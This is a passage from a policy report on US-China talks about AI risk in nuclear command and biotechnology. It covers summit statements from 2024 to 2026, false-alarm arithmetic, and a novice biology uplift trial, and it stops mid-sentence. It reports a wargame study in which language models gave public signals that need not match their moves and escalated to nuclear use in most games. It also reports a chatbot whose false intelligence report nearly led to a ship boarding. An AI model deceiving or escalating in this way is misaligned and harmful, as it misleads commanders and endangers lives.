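# US-China cooperation on AI risks in nuclear command and biotechnology: where joint safeguards might start

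## What the two governments have agreed since 2024

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models and own two of its three largest nuclear arsenals. Since 2024 their governments have talked, on and off, about the risks of AI, including its use in decisions about nuclear weapons. The results so far are modest: a few sentences from the presidents, one round of official talks in Geneva and, since September 2026, a dialogue on AI and a promise to set up a channel for AI incidents. None of this is a treaty. The most specific commitment came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, according to the White House, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

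The record needs careful reading because the two governments usually publish separate, differing accounts of the same meeting, and some of the most quoted "agreements" rest on what one official told a television channel afterwards.

### The arsenals and the basic terms

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 5,460 nuclear warheads, the United States about 5,180 and China about 600. The Russian and American totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. China publishes no count, and the estimate for China goes out of date fastest because, according to the institute, its arsenal was growing by about 100 warheads a year. New START, which never included China, capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. It expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the size of any of the three arsenals.

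Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. It includes people and procedures as well as satellites, radars and cables. A state can use AI in NC3 and still leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person. For example, software might help to judge whether a radar track is a missile (early warning), or sort information and propose options to a commander (decision support).

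Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that trusts this capability can wait when a warning comes in, rather than fire early for fear of losing its weapons in the first hour. China, unlike the United States, has a declared policy of no first use, a promise never to use nuclear weapons before an opponent does. A country that makes this promise depends heavily on its second strike.

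Rivals who cannot agree to limit weapons sometimes agree instead on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without restricting the weapons. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and advance notice of missile tests is another. Verification is more demanding because it requires ways to check whether the other party is keeping an agreement, such as inspections, satellite images and data exchanges. New START provided for inspectors, but nothing in the published wording on AI since 2024 does.

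Much of the groundwork happens in unofficial, or Track 2, dialogues between experts who do not represent their governments but often inform them. One such series held its thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). More than 30 people took part, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They used scenarios to sort AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by "loss of control".

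A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer normally keeps it on its own servers and can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. Once people have downloaded it, neither the developer nor its government can control how it is used. A US-China agreement on how companies run their models would therefore do little about copies that people already have.

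### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Xi and Biden agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Filoli, an estate south of San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, as Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued separate accounts of the meeting but no joint statement.

The two delegations seem to have come with different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares who attended. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which treated the session as specialised risk management. China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies attended in support, and Beijing appeared to see the talks more as part of a steadier relationship, much as it had once seen climate talks. Both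 sides called the meeting "constructive", according to China Daily, but four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation to American chip controls.

A second round looked likely in late August 2024, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing. The Chinese press release pointed to one, as Geopolitechs noted in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). But it had not happened by early September 2026, when *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gave May 2024 as the date of the last official AI dialogue. Xiao Qian, who is deputy director of the Tsinghua center and regularly takes part in the unofficial talks, found the gap of more than two years "remarkable" given the pace of the technology.

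In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi went further than their officials and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) quoted this American wording in their Reuters article *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, and wrote that it would be the two countries' first such declaration.

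The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not what software may do before a person makes that decision. Press summaries have tended to overstate its scope. The Los Angeles Times, for example, later described an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, which would rule out much early-warning and decision-support software that the White House wording does not cover.

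Biden had two months left in office. Sullivan told the newspaper that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

### Beijing, May 2026

According to the same newspaper, they changed their minds because of Mythos, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Before Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, American officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. One senior official told reporters that the form of such a channel was "yet to be determined".

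The summit produced an agreement to talk about AI, and the clearest official statement of it came from the Chinese side several days later. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or names. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would soon lead the American side of the dialogue, had described a more specific aim, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

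The summit's headline phrase was similarly loose. The White House wrote in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Nuclear specialists use "strategic stability" fairly precisely, to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first, but the presidents were using it for the relationship as a whole. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it. In her reading, Washington got a list of deals from the summit, while Beijing got a doctrine. The phrase is not evidence that the two governments agreed on anything about nuclear forces.

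By July the two governments were planning AI talks for September, before Xi's return visit. The talks would be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

### Washington, September 2026

The talks were part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent met in New York on Sunday 20 September to discuss tariffs and related business. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in a single sentence, which says they "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Xi's state visit followed, and at its end each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes the passages on AI from both lists.

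| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

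The two texts are so similar that the governments must have negotiated the wording, or at least exchanged drafts. The only differences are the preposition in the third row and the name for AI. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability at nearly everything, so a reader who took the American text literally would expect the channel to cover much less than it does.

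It is unclear whether Xi accepted the term. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry politely avoided the question. In a reply quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, it said that Beijing "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The ministry continued to write "AI". The choice of term has no practical effect, but it illustrates the problem of one government announcing an agreement that the other neither confirms nor denies.

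Who runs the dialogue matters more. According to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, He and Bessent set it up under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, as the lead trade negotiators. In Geneva, by contrast, the National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington. The new arrangement helps because the two men meet often and have the presidents' attention. But neither is responsible for nuclear forces or public health, and the same two officials now have to handle both quarrels over tariffs or chips and warnings about a runaway model.

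The two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The agency listed this agreement separately from the eight outcomes, which include AI, and did not indicate that the military and AI channels would connect.

Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the incident channel. The leaders' remarks, both quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), give little help and do not sound like descriptions of the same policy. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi, speaking at the White House, called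 on both countries to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control".

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue to date in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it aimed to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". These words come from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, but Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) matches it closely. Bessent described the incident channel as still being established, so it was presumably not yet working.

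Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific summit and three days after Washington again tightened its chip controls. The best-known result is an understanding on military AI, made public in a single interview. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then restated this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times carried Reuters' account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

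Taken at face value, this covers military action in general, whereas Lima covered only nuclear use. But "involved" is weaker than Lima's "control". Bessent's two versions also differ on whether the rule applies to any military decision or only to major operations, which negotiators would have had to settle in an agreed text.

The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, VOA reported the following week, and no Chinese confirmation has come to light. Beijing's published account is more general. Xi urged Trump to work with him to head off the security risks of AI and ensure that it "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, a Romanian report drawing on The Guardian, paraphrases the Chinese account at greater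 length. It includes the same line and also does not mention military decisions. Xi had used nearly the same words at the White House in September.

Bessent may still be right. Leaders agree on things in conversation that their staffs never write down, and a principle about human control is consistent with what Xi says in public. But the Lima wording came from a White House statement, while the Shenzhen wording is one participant's recollection on television. Either government could disavow the Shenzhen wording without contradicting anything it has published. Any effort to build on Shenzhen should start by getting Beijing to state the principle.

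The other results are even vaguer. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that, according to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Washington had not yet published its version at the time. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails", but it is an aggregator's summary and names no guardrail.

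Later the same day Vladimir Putin joined them, and the three presidents issued a declaration. They "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, without setting a date. The Korea Times quoted both passages in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, and neither mentions AI. The three did not announce any negotiation to limit arsenals. Trump has wanted a three-way reduction treaty since his first term, but China has always refused, saying its arsenal is far smaller than the other two. The warhead estimates support this. Putin told reporters the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would have to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" and asked for "much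 more than rhetoric".

The declaration's promise of three-way talks on nuclear risk is loose, but it gives diplomats a place to raise AI in NC3, which the trade-led dialogue does not obviously provide. Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level, though he did not say on what.

### The November round, and the missing subject of biology

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. Sources also disagree about which round was the first. China's Commerce Ministry counts the September talks as the first session, while Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the American administration, places the "inaugural" talks in November. The White House had written of the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one, so the Chinese count is probably right and "inaugural" a slip.

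There are at least three possibilities for November. The Korea Times took the White House's "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, in which case the round was what the presidents said to each other about AI before and during lunch. Bessent was also in Shenzhen, and he and his Chinese counterpart may have held an unannounced session there. The date may also have slipped. No agenda, list of participants or result has surfaced that would show which of these happened. The next natural occasion is December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

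Less is on record about biological risk than about nuclear risk. The two governments' statements on AI from Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen do not mention biological risk in the passages news agencies have quoted, and it is unclear whether any fuller official text does. The closest item in the Chinese account of the Beijing summit is a promise of more exchanges on public health, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed between trade and agriculture. Those exchanges could eventually cover engineered pathogens, though nothing suggests that anyone intended this.

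Bessent said in September that future discussions could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, Yeni Şafak reported. This is one official's list of possible topics, and no Chinese official appears to have repeated it. Chinese experts outside government have been more willing to discuss these risks. In a text published by CISS, one speaker described AI and biology as a shared danger because small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that once required an advanced state laboratory, and said neither country would benefit. A scholar whose views were summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China made a similar point about non-state actors, but called a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic". She would begin with narrow topics where both sides clearly share the risk, such as technical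 exchanges on how to test models for safety.

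## How AI could make a nuclear crisis worse

The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima covers only one of several steps between the first sign of a missile and a launch order. Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything that informs a leader's decision on whether to launch (quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026).

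AI could do harm at the other steps in four ways. It could produce a false or distorted warning, commanders could trust it too much, it could shorten the time for a decision, and it could help one country find the other's hidden missiles. The last could happen even if neither country used AI in NC3.

### From sensor to launch order

The chain starts with detection. American satellites and radars already use partly automated software to detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to determine from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile.

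China's work on detection is harder to see. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul reviewed thousands of the Chinese military's public tenders from 2023 and 2024. They found requests for software that improves sensors and merges their data, but the tenders cover command and intelligence in general. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that such software also serves China's missile warning.

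In the next stage, assessment, officers work out whether a track on the screen is an attack, a test or a fault. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence in one tool that highlights connections analysts might miss, according to Agahi. The Chinese tenders for data fusion suggest a similar interest.

The next step is advising the leader, and US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, has said that it wants AI to improve its decision-making, according to UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, a Taiwanese summary of the New York Times article. At the command's annual symposium, its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, mentioned integrating AI alongside NC3 modernization (Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*). These statements are so general that they could refer to software that summarises reports or to software that ranks options for a nuclear strike.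 The work also seems to be moving slowly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

China may have a stronger motive here. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a later article by the researchers who studied the tenders. According to that article, China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. They want software to anticipate an enemy's moves and make up for the military's lack of combat experience. Leaders with those worries about conventional war presumably have them about nuclear war too, though this is again an inference.

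Under both countries' stated policy, a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026) notes that the United States officially affirms human control over that decision.

After the decision, the order has to be transmitted and carried out. The documented American use of AI in transmission is defensive, and Scharre and Depp mention work on the cybersecurity of NC3. The clearest evidence on execution concerns China. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past defences. Such software would steer a missile after someone had ordered its launch.

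Chinese military writing as a whole is more ambitious than this thin record of nuclear projects. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, describe AI as central to "intelligentization", Xi's programme for the next stage of military modernization. The most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century. According to Annahar's *The rise of algorithmic war*, the study draws on more than 100 articles and statements by commanders, and stresses logistics and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Neither is specifically nuclear, but a kill chain that can find and hit a moving ship has much in common with one for moving missile launchers, so AI built for conventional warfare matters to both countries' nuclear forces.

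### False alarms

Good sensors are not enough to make an alarm believable. A hypothetical warning system might detect 99% of real attacks and raise one false alarm every 1,000 days.

Suppose first that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A million days would include about one real attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 0.1% of the time. Then suppose that a crisis raises the daily chance to one in 1,000. A million days at that level of risk would include about 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about 999 false alarms. An alarm would now be real about half the time, even though the sensors were the same.

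In general, if *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the share of attacks the system detects and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The same formula gives a rough idea of what AI might add:

| Illustrative warning system | Alarm is real if the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000,000 | Alarm is real if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
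| One false alarm per 1,000 days | 0.1% | 50% |
| One false alarm per 10,000 days | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent systems, each with one false alarm per 1,000 days, both raise the alarm | 49% | 99.9% |

A filter that removes nine in ten false alarms makes little difference in peacetime, because 99% of the remaining alarms would still be false. It helps a great deal in the crisis, but about one in eleven of the remaining alarms would still be false, and a commander who has come to rely on the filter may not check whether an alarm is false.

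In both columns, a second system helps more than the filter, but only if the two systems are independent. If one AI program merges satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, a single fault in that program can make it look as if both systems had detected an attack. This is a reason to be careful with data fusion, which both militaries want.

The crisis column is probably also optimistic. False alarms are likely to become more frequent when both sides are moving forces and jamming each other's sensors, and an enemy might deliberately feed in false data. No one knows the daily chance of an attack, so the leader has to estimate it, and a frightened leader will give a high estimate.

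During the Cold War, people caught errors in nuclear warning systems. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario appeared on live screens at the North American air defence command, showing a massive Soviet attack. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack.

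On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the Soviet Union's new warning satellites to report five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not wait for ground radars to confirm the launch, because they detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon. He reported a false alarm, partly because he did not trust the new system and partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

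AI would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. Software that looks for inconsistent readings would probably have caught the 1980 fault, since different command posts were seeing different numbers. The 1979 data were harder to catch because someone had written them to look like a plausible attack, and only a program with access to the raw sensor feeds could have exposed them. In 1983, Petrov relied on his idea of what an American first strike would look like, which was not in the sensor data. In terms of the calculation, he started from a low chance of attack. Another officer might have started from a higher one in that tense month, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on September 1.

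### The case for AI in early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning can point to the same incidents. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several of the false alarms, and software can monitor sensors for the unusual patterns that faulty equipment produces. It can also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and process more satellite and radar data than human analysts could handle in a crisis.

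Faster assessment of a warning could give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, whatever software either country uses. If AI cut the assessment from eight minutes to two (illustrative figures again), the president would have six more minutes to question the warning, wait for another sensor or call Beijing. Governments would have to reserve those minutes for such checks, perhaps with a rule that no adviser may present strike options until a second sensor has reported. Otherwise leaders could easily be pressed to decide sooner.

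Agahi argues that software that is good at detecting a launch may still lack the political and military context to judge whether the launch is a threat. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another nuclear power, so developers have to train such software on missile tests, space launches and simulations, which may not resemble a real attack.

The benefits seem clearest for narrow tools whose errors people can check, such as one that flags a broken radar, and most doubtful for a program that merges all the available information into a single verdict.

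### Trusting the machine too much

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with AI, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published in September.

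Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells the CNN story. An analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

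The account relies on four unnamed sources, only two of whom described the boarding party, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The basic sequence is plausible and detailed enough to take seriously, but it comes from only one news organisation.

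The incident did not involve NC3, and people made every decision. But the second use of AI made a chatbot's guess look like the kind of document officers normally trust, so they could not see how weak the evidence was. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, one source said this was not the only such error since AI tools spread through the government, and several said young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools. Officials also told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces.

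People tend to accept a machine's answer even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. This bias can affect a nuclear crisis through ordinary military software. A SIPRI report warned that AI in conventional systems already shortens decision times and inclines commanders to follow a machine's recommendations, according to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*. Two Chinese military institutes also warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, Clubic reports.

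Too little trust in AI is also dangerous. Operators who have seen a system raise many false alarms may dismiss a real one, and a government that fears this may tell them to defer to the software. It is difficult to teach operators how much to trust the system when they never experience a real attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

If commanders come to rely on AI for advice, the kind of advice it gives matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

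On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. The moves came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only that player knew it was an accident.

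In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield. In 76%, a player threatened strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2's moves up to the top of the ladder. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, which de-escalated after only 25% of them.

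The effect of deadlines is more relevant to early warning. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

But these numbers do not transfer to a real military system. The tournament had only 21 games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Some instructions practically encouraged an attack, such as a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Accidents, all of them escalatory, occurred in 86% of games. All three developers have since released stronger models, which might behave differently. The tournament had no human players, so the 95% cannot be compared with a human rate. Payne does cite earlier work by Lamparth and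 colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

Payne writes that no one is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic worry is that a staff officer with a twenty-minute deadline will ask a chatbot to summarise the situation and list the options. The experiment suggests that the chatbot's answer may depend heavily on whether the officer mentions the deadline.

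### Ninety seconds to decide

Chinese military researchers worry about time for a different reason. On 23 November 2026, the New York Times published a review by its correspondent Chris Buckley of more than 100 recent Chinese civilian and military studies. In one, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

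The 90-second figure comes from a scenario, and there is good reason to doubt it. AI can speed up the sorting of sensor data. But much of the 15 to 30 minutes passes while officers confer, someone reaches the president, and the president listens, asks questions and decides. To cut all of this to 90 seconds, Washington would have to remove nearly all the deliberation, and its policy of human control would then mean very little.

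The risk also depends on which decision the researchers mean. If the United States were responding to incoming missiles, faster processing would leave the president more of the half-hour to think. If it were planning a first strike, faster processing would help it hit a Chinese missile launcher before the launcher could move or fire. Chinese analysts fear the second case. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the New York Times that China worries the United States could strike quickly whenever a weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, UDN reports. Even then, the 90 seconds would cover only the decision, and the launcher would still have to be tracked until a missile reached it.

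Even if the 90-second figure is wrong, a government that expects its rival to decide that quickly has an incentive to prepare orders in advance, give more authority to lower-level commanders or fire on the first warning. Its rival will see some of these preparations and may respond in kind. Both could end up with less time to decide than missile flight times allow, even though neither had built the system the other feared.

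### Finding hidden missiles

China has a smaller arsenal than the United States, so its more basic concern is how many missiles would survive a first strike. It moves some missiles around on trucks, puts others on submarines and has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, all of which make a first strike harder. AI could help an attacker find the mobile launchers. Satellites already collect far more images than people can examine, and software can search them for a launcher and follow it from one image to the next. The United States is trying to develop ways of tracking mobile missiles from space, according to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*.

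An attack on missiles found this way would not have to be nuclear. Chinese experts have long feared that precise conventional weapons could threaten their nuclear forces, according to a Jamestown Foundation analysis. The danger is hard to regulate because conventional missiles and ordinary image-analysis software could put China's second-strike capability at risk even if an American president kept full personal control over every nuclear weapon, as Lima requires.

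A first strike would be extremely risky even with tracking far better than any country has demonstrated. If China had 100 mobile launchers and the United States had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, about ten would survive, which is enough to destroy several cities. At 99%, about one would survive on average, and if the launchers' fates were independent, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one did.

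Missile defence makes the gamble look less dangerous, because it might stop one or two missiles even if it could never stop 100. Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua center that hosts the unofficial dialogue, told the New York Times that China has to consider an extreme case in which the United States might rely on AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence together to weaken China's retaliation (quoted by UDN).

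The review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and it includes no official statement from Beijing, as La Nouvelle Tribune points out. Chinese experts have tended to overestimate American military AI. An earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind the research on Chinese tenders, compared their fears to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed the Soviets were ahead. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, gave the New York Times a more solid reason for Chinese concern: the American lead in advanced chips.

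Each country fears, or may soon fear, that the other could find and destroy its nuclear forces. According to The Decoder, China is investing in underwater vehicles and sensor networks with the long-term goal of tracking American submarines worldwide. Those submarines are the part of the American arsenal most likely to survive an attack.

The Chinese fears may affect policy even if they are exaggerated. Clubic reports that the Pentagon expects China's arsenal to grow to about 1,000 warheads by 2030. Xi began the build-up about a decade ago, and Chinese experts were already alarmed by American missile defences, so AI cannot be the main cause. But worry about AI gives Beijing another reason to continue the build-up and refuse limits.

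AI may also encourage China to fire sooner. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted growing Chinese interest in launch under attack, which means firing after a warning but before the enemy's missiles land. Al Bayan describes China's leaders as having to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of the whole arsenal.

Adopting launch under attack would expose China to the danger of false alarms. A country that can wait before retaliating has time to discover that an alarm is false, but one that plans to fire on warning has to decide within minutes. If it launches in response to a false alarm, it will have used nuclear weapons first, whatever its declared policy.

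## How AI could make biological harm easier

A nuclear crisis involves a few governments that already own the weapons, but biological harm could also come from a small group with no weapons stockpile, because pathogens replicate. Many people worry that AI will give such a group skills that used to take years of training. The best experiment so far found little sign of this with models from mid-2025, but AI companies still restrict their newest models in case they could help such a group.

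### Advisers and design tools

General models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, explain published science, draft plans and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, predict or propose proteins, genes or whole genomes. A general model is most useful to someone attempting a known procedure, while a design tool could help an expert make something that does not exist in nature.

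| Obstacle | General model | Biological design tool | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explains the science and answers questions | Adds little | Noticing a wrong answer |
| Planning | Puts the work in order | Adds little | Adapting when the plan fails |
| Laboratory skill | Suggests causes of a failure | Adds nothing | Practice by hand |
| Design | Helps a user run a design tool | Proposes new sequences | Knowing which designs work |
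| Materials | Gives general advice | Adds nothing | Equipment, supplies and sellers' checks on DNA orders |
| Testing | Helps interpret results | Ranks designs in advance | Building and testing them |

The two kinds of system are starting to work together. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that these agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools, from planning to automated laboratory work. A user would then need less expertise to run a design tool, but would still need a laboratory.

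### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, with no teacher or written procedure, they attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

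The researchers assigned the participants at random. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The models did not help on this measure, but so few people succeeded that one more success in the first group would have made the rates nearly equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19% in the two groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Within its margin of error, a model could have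 done anything from cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

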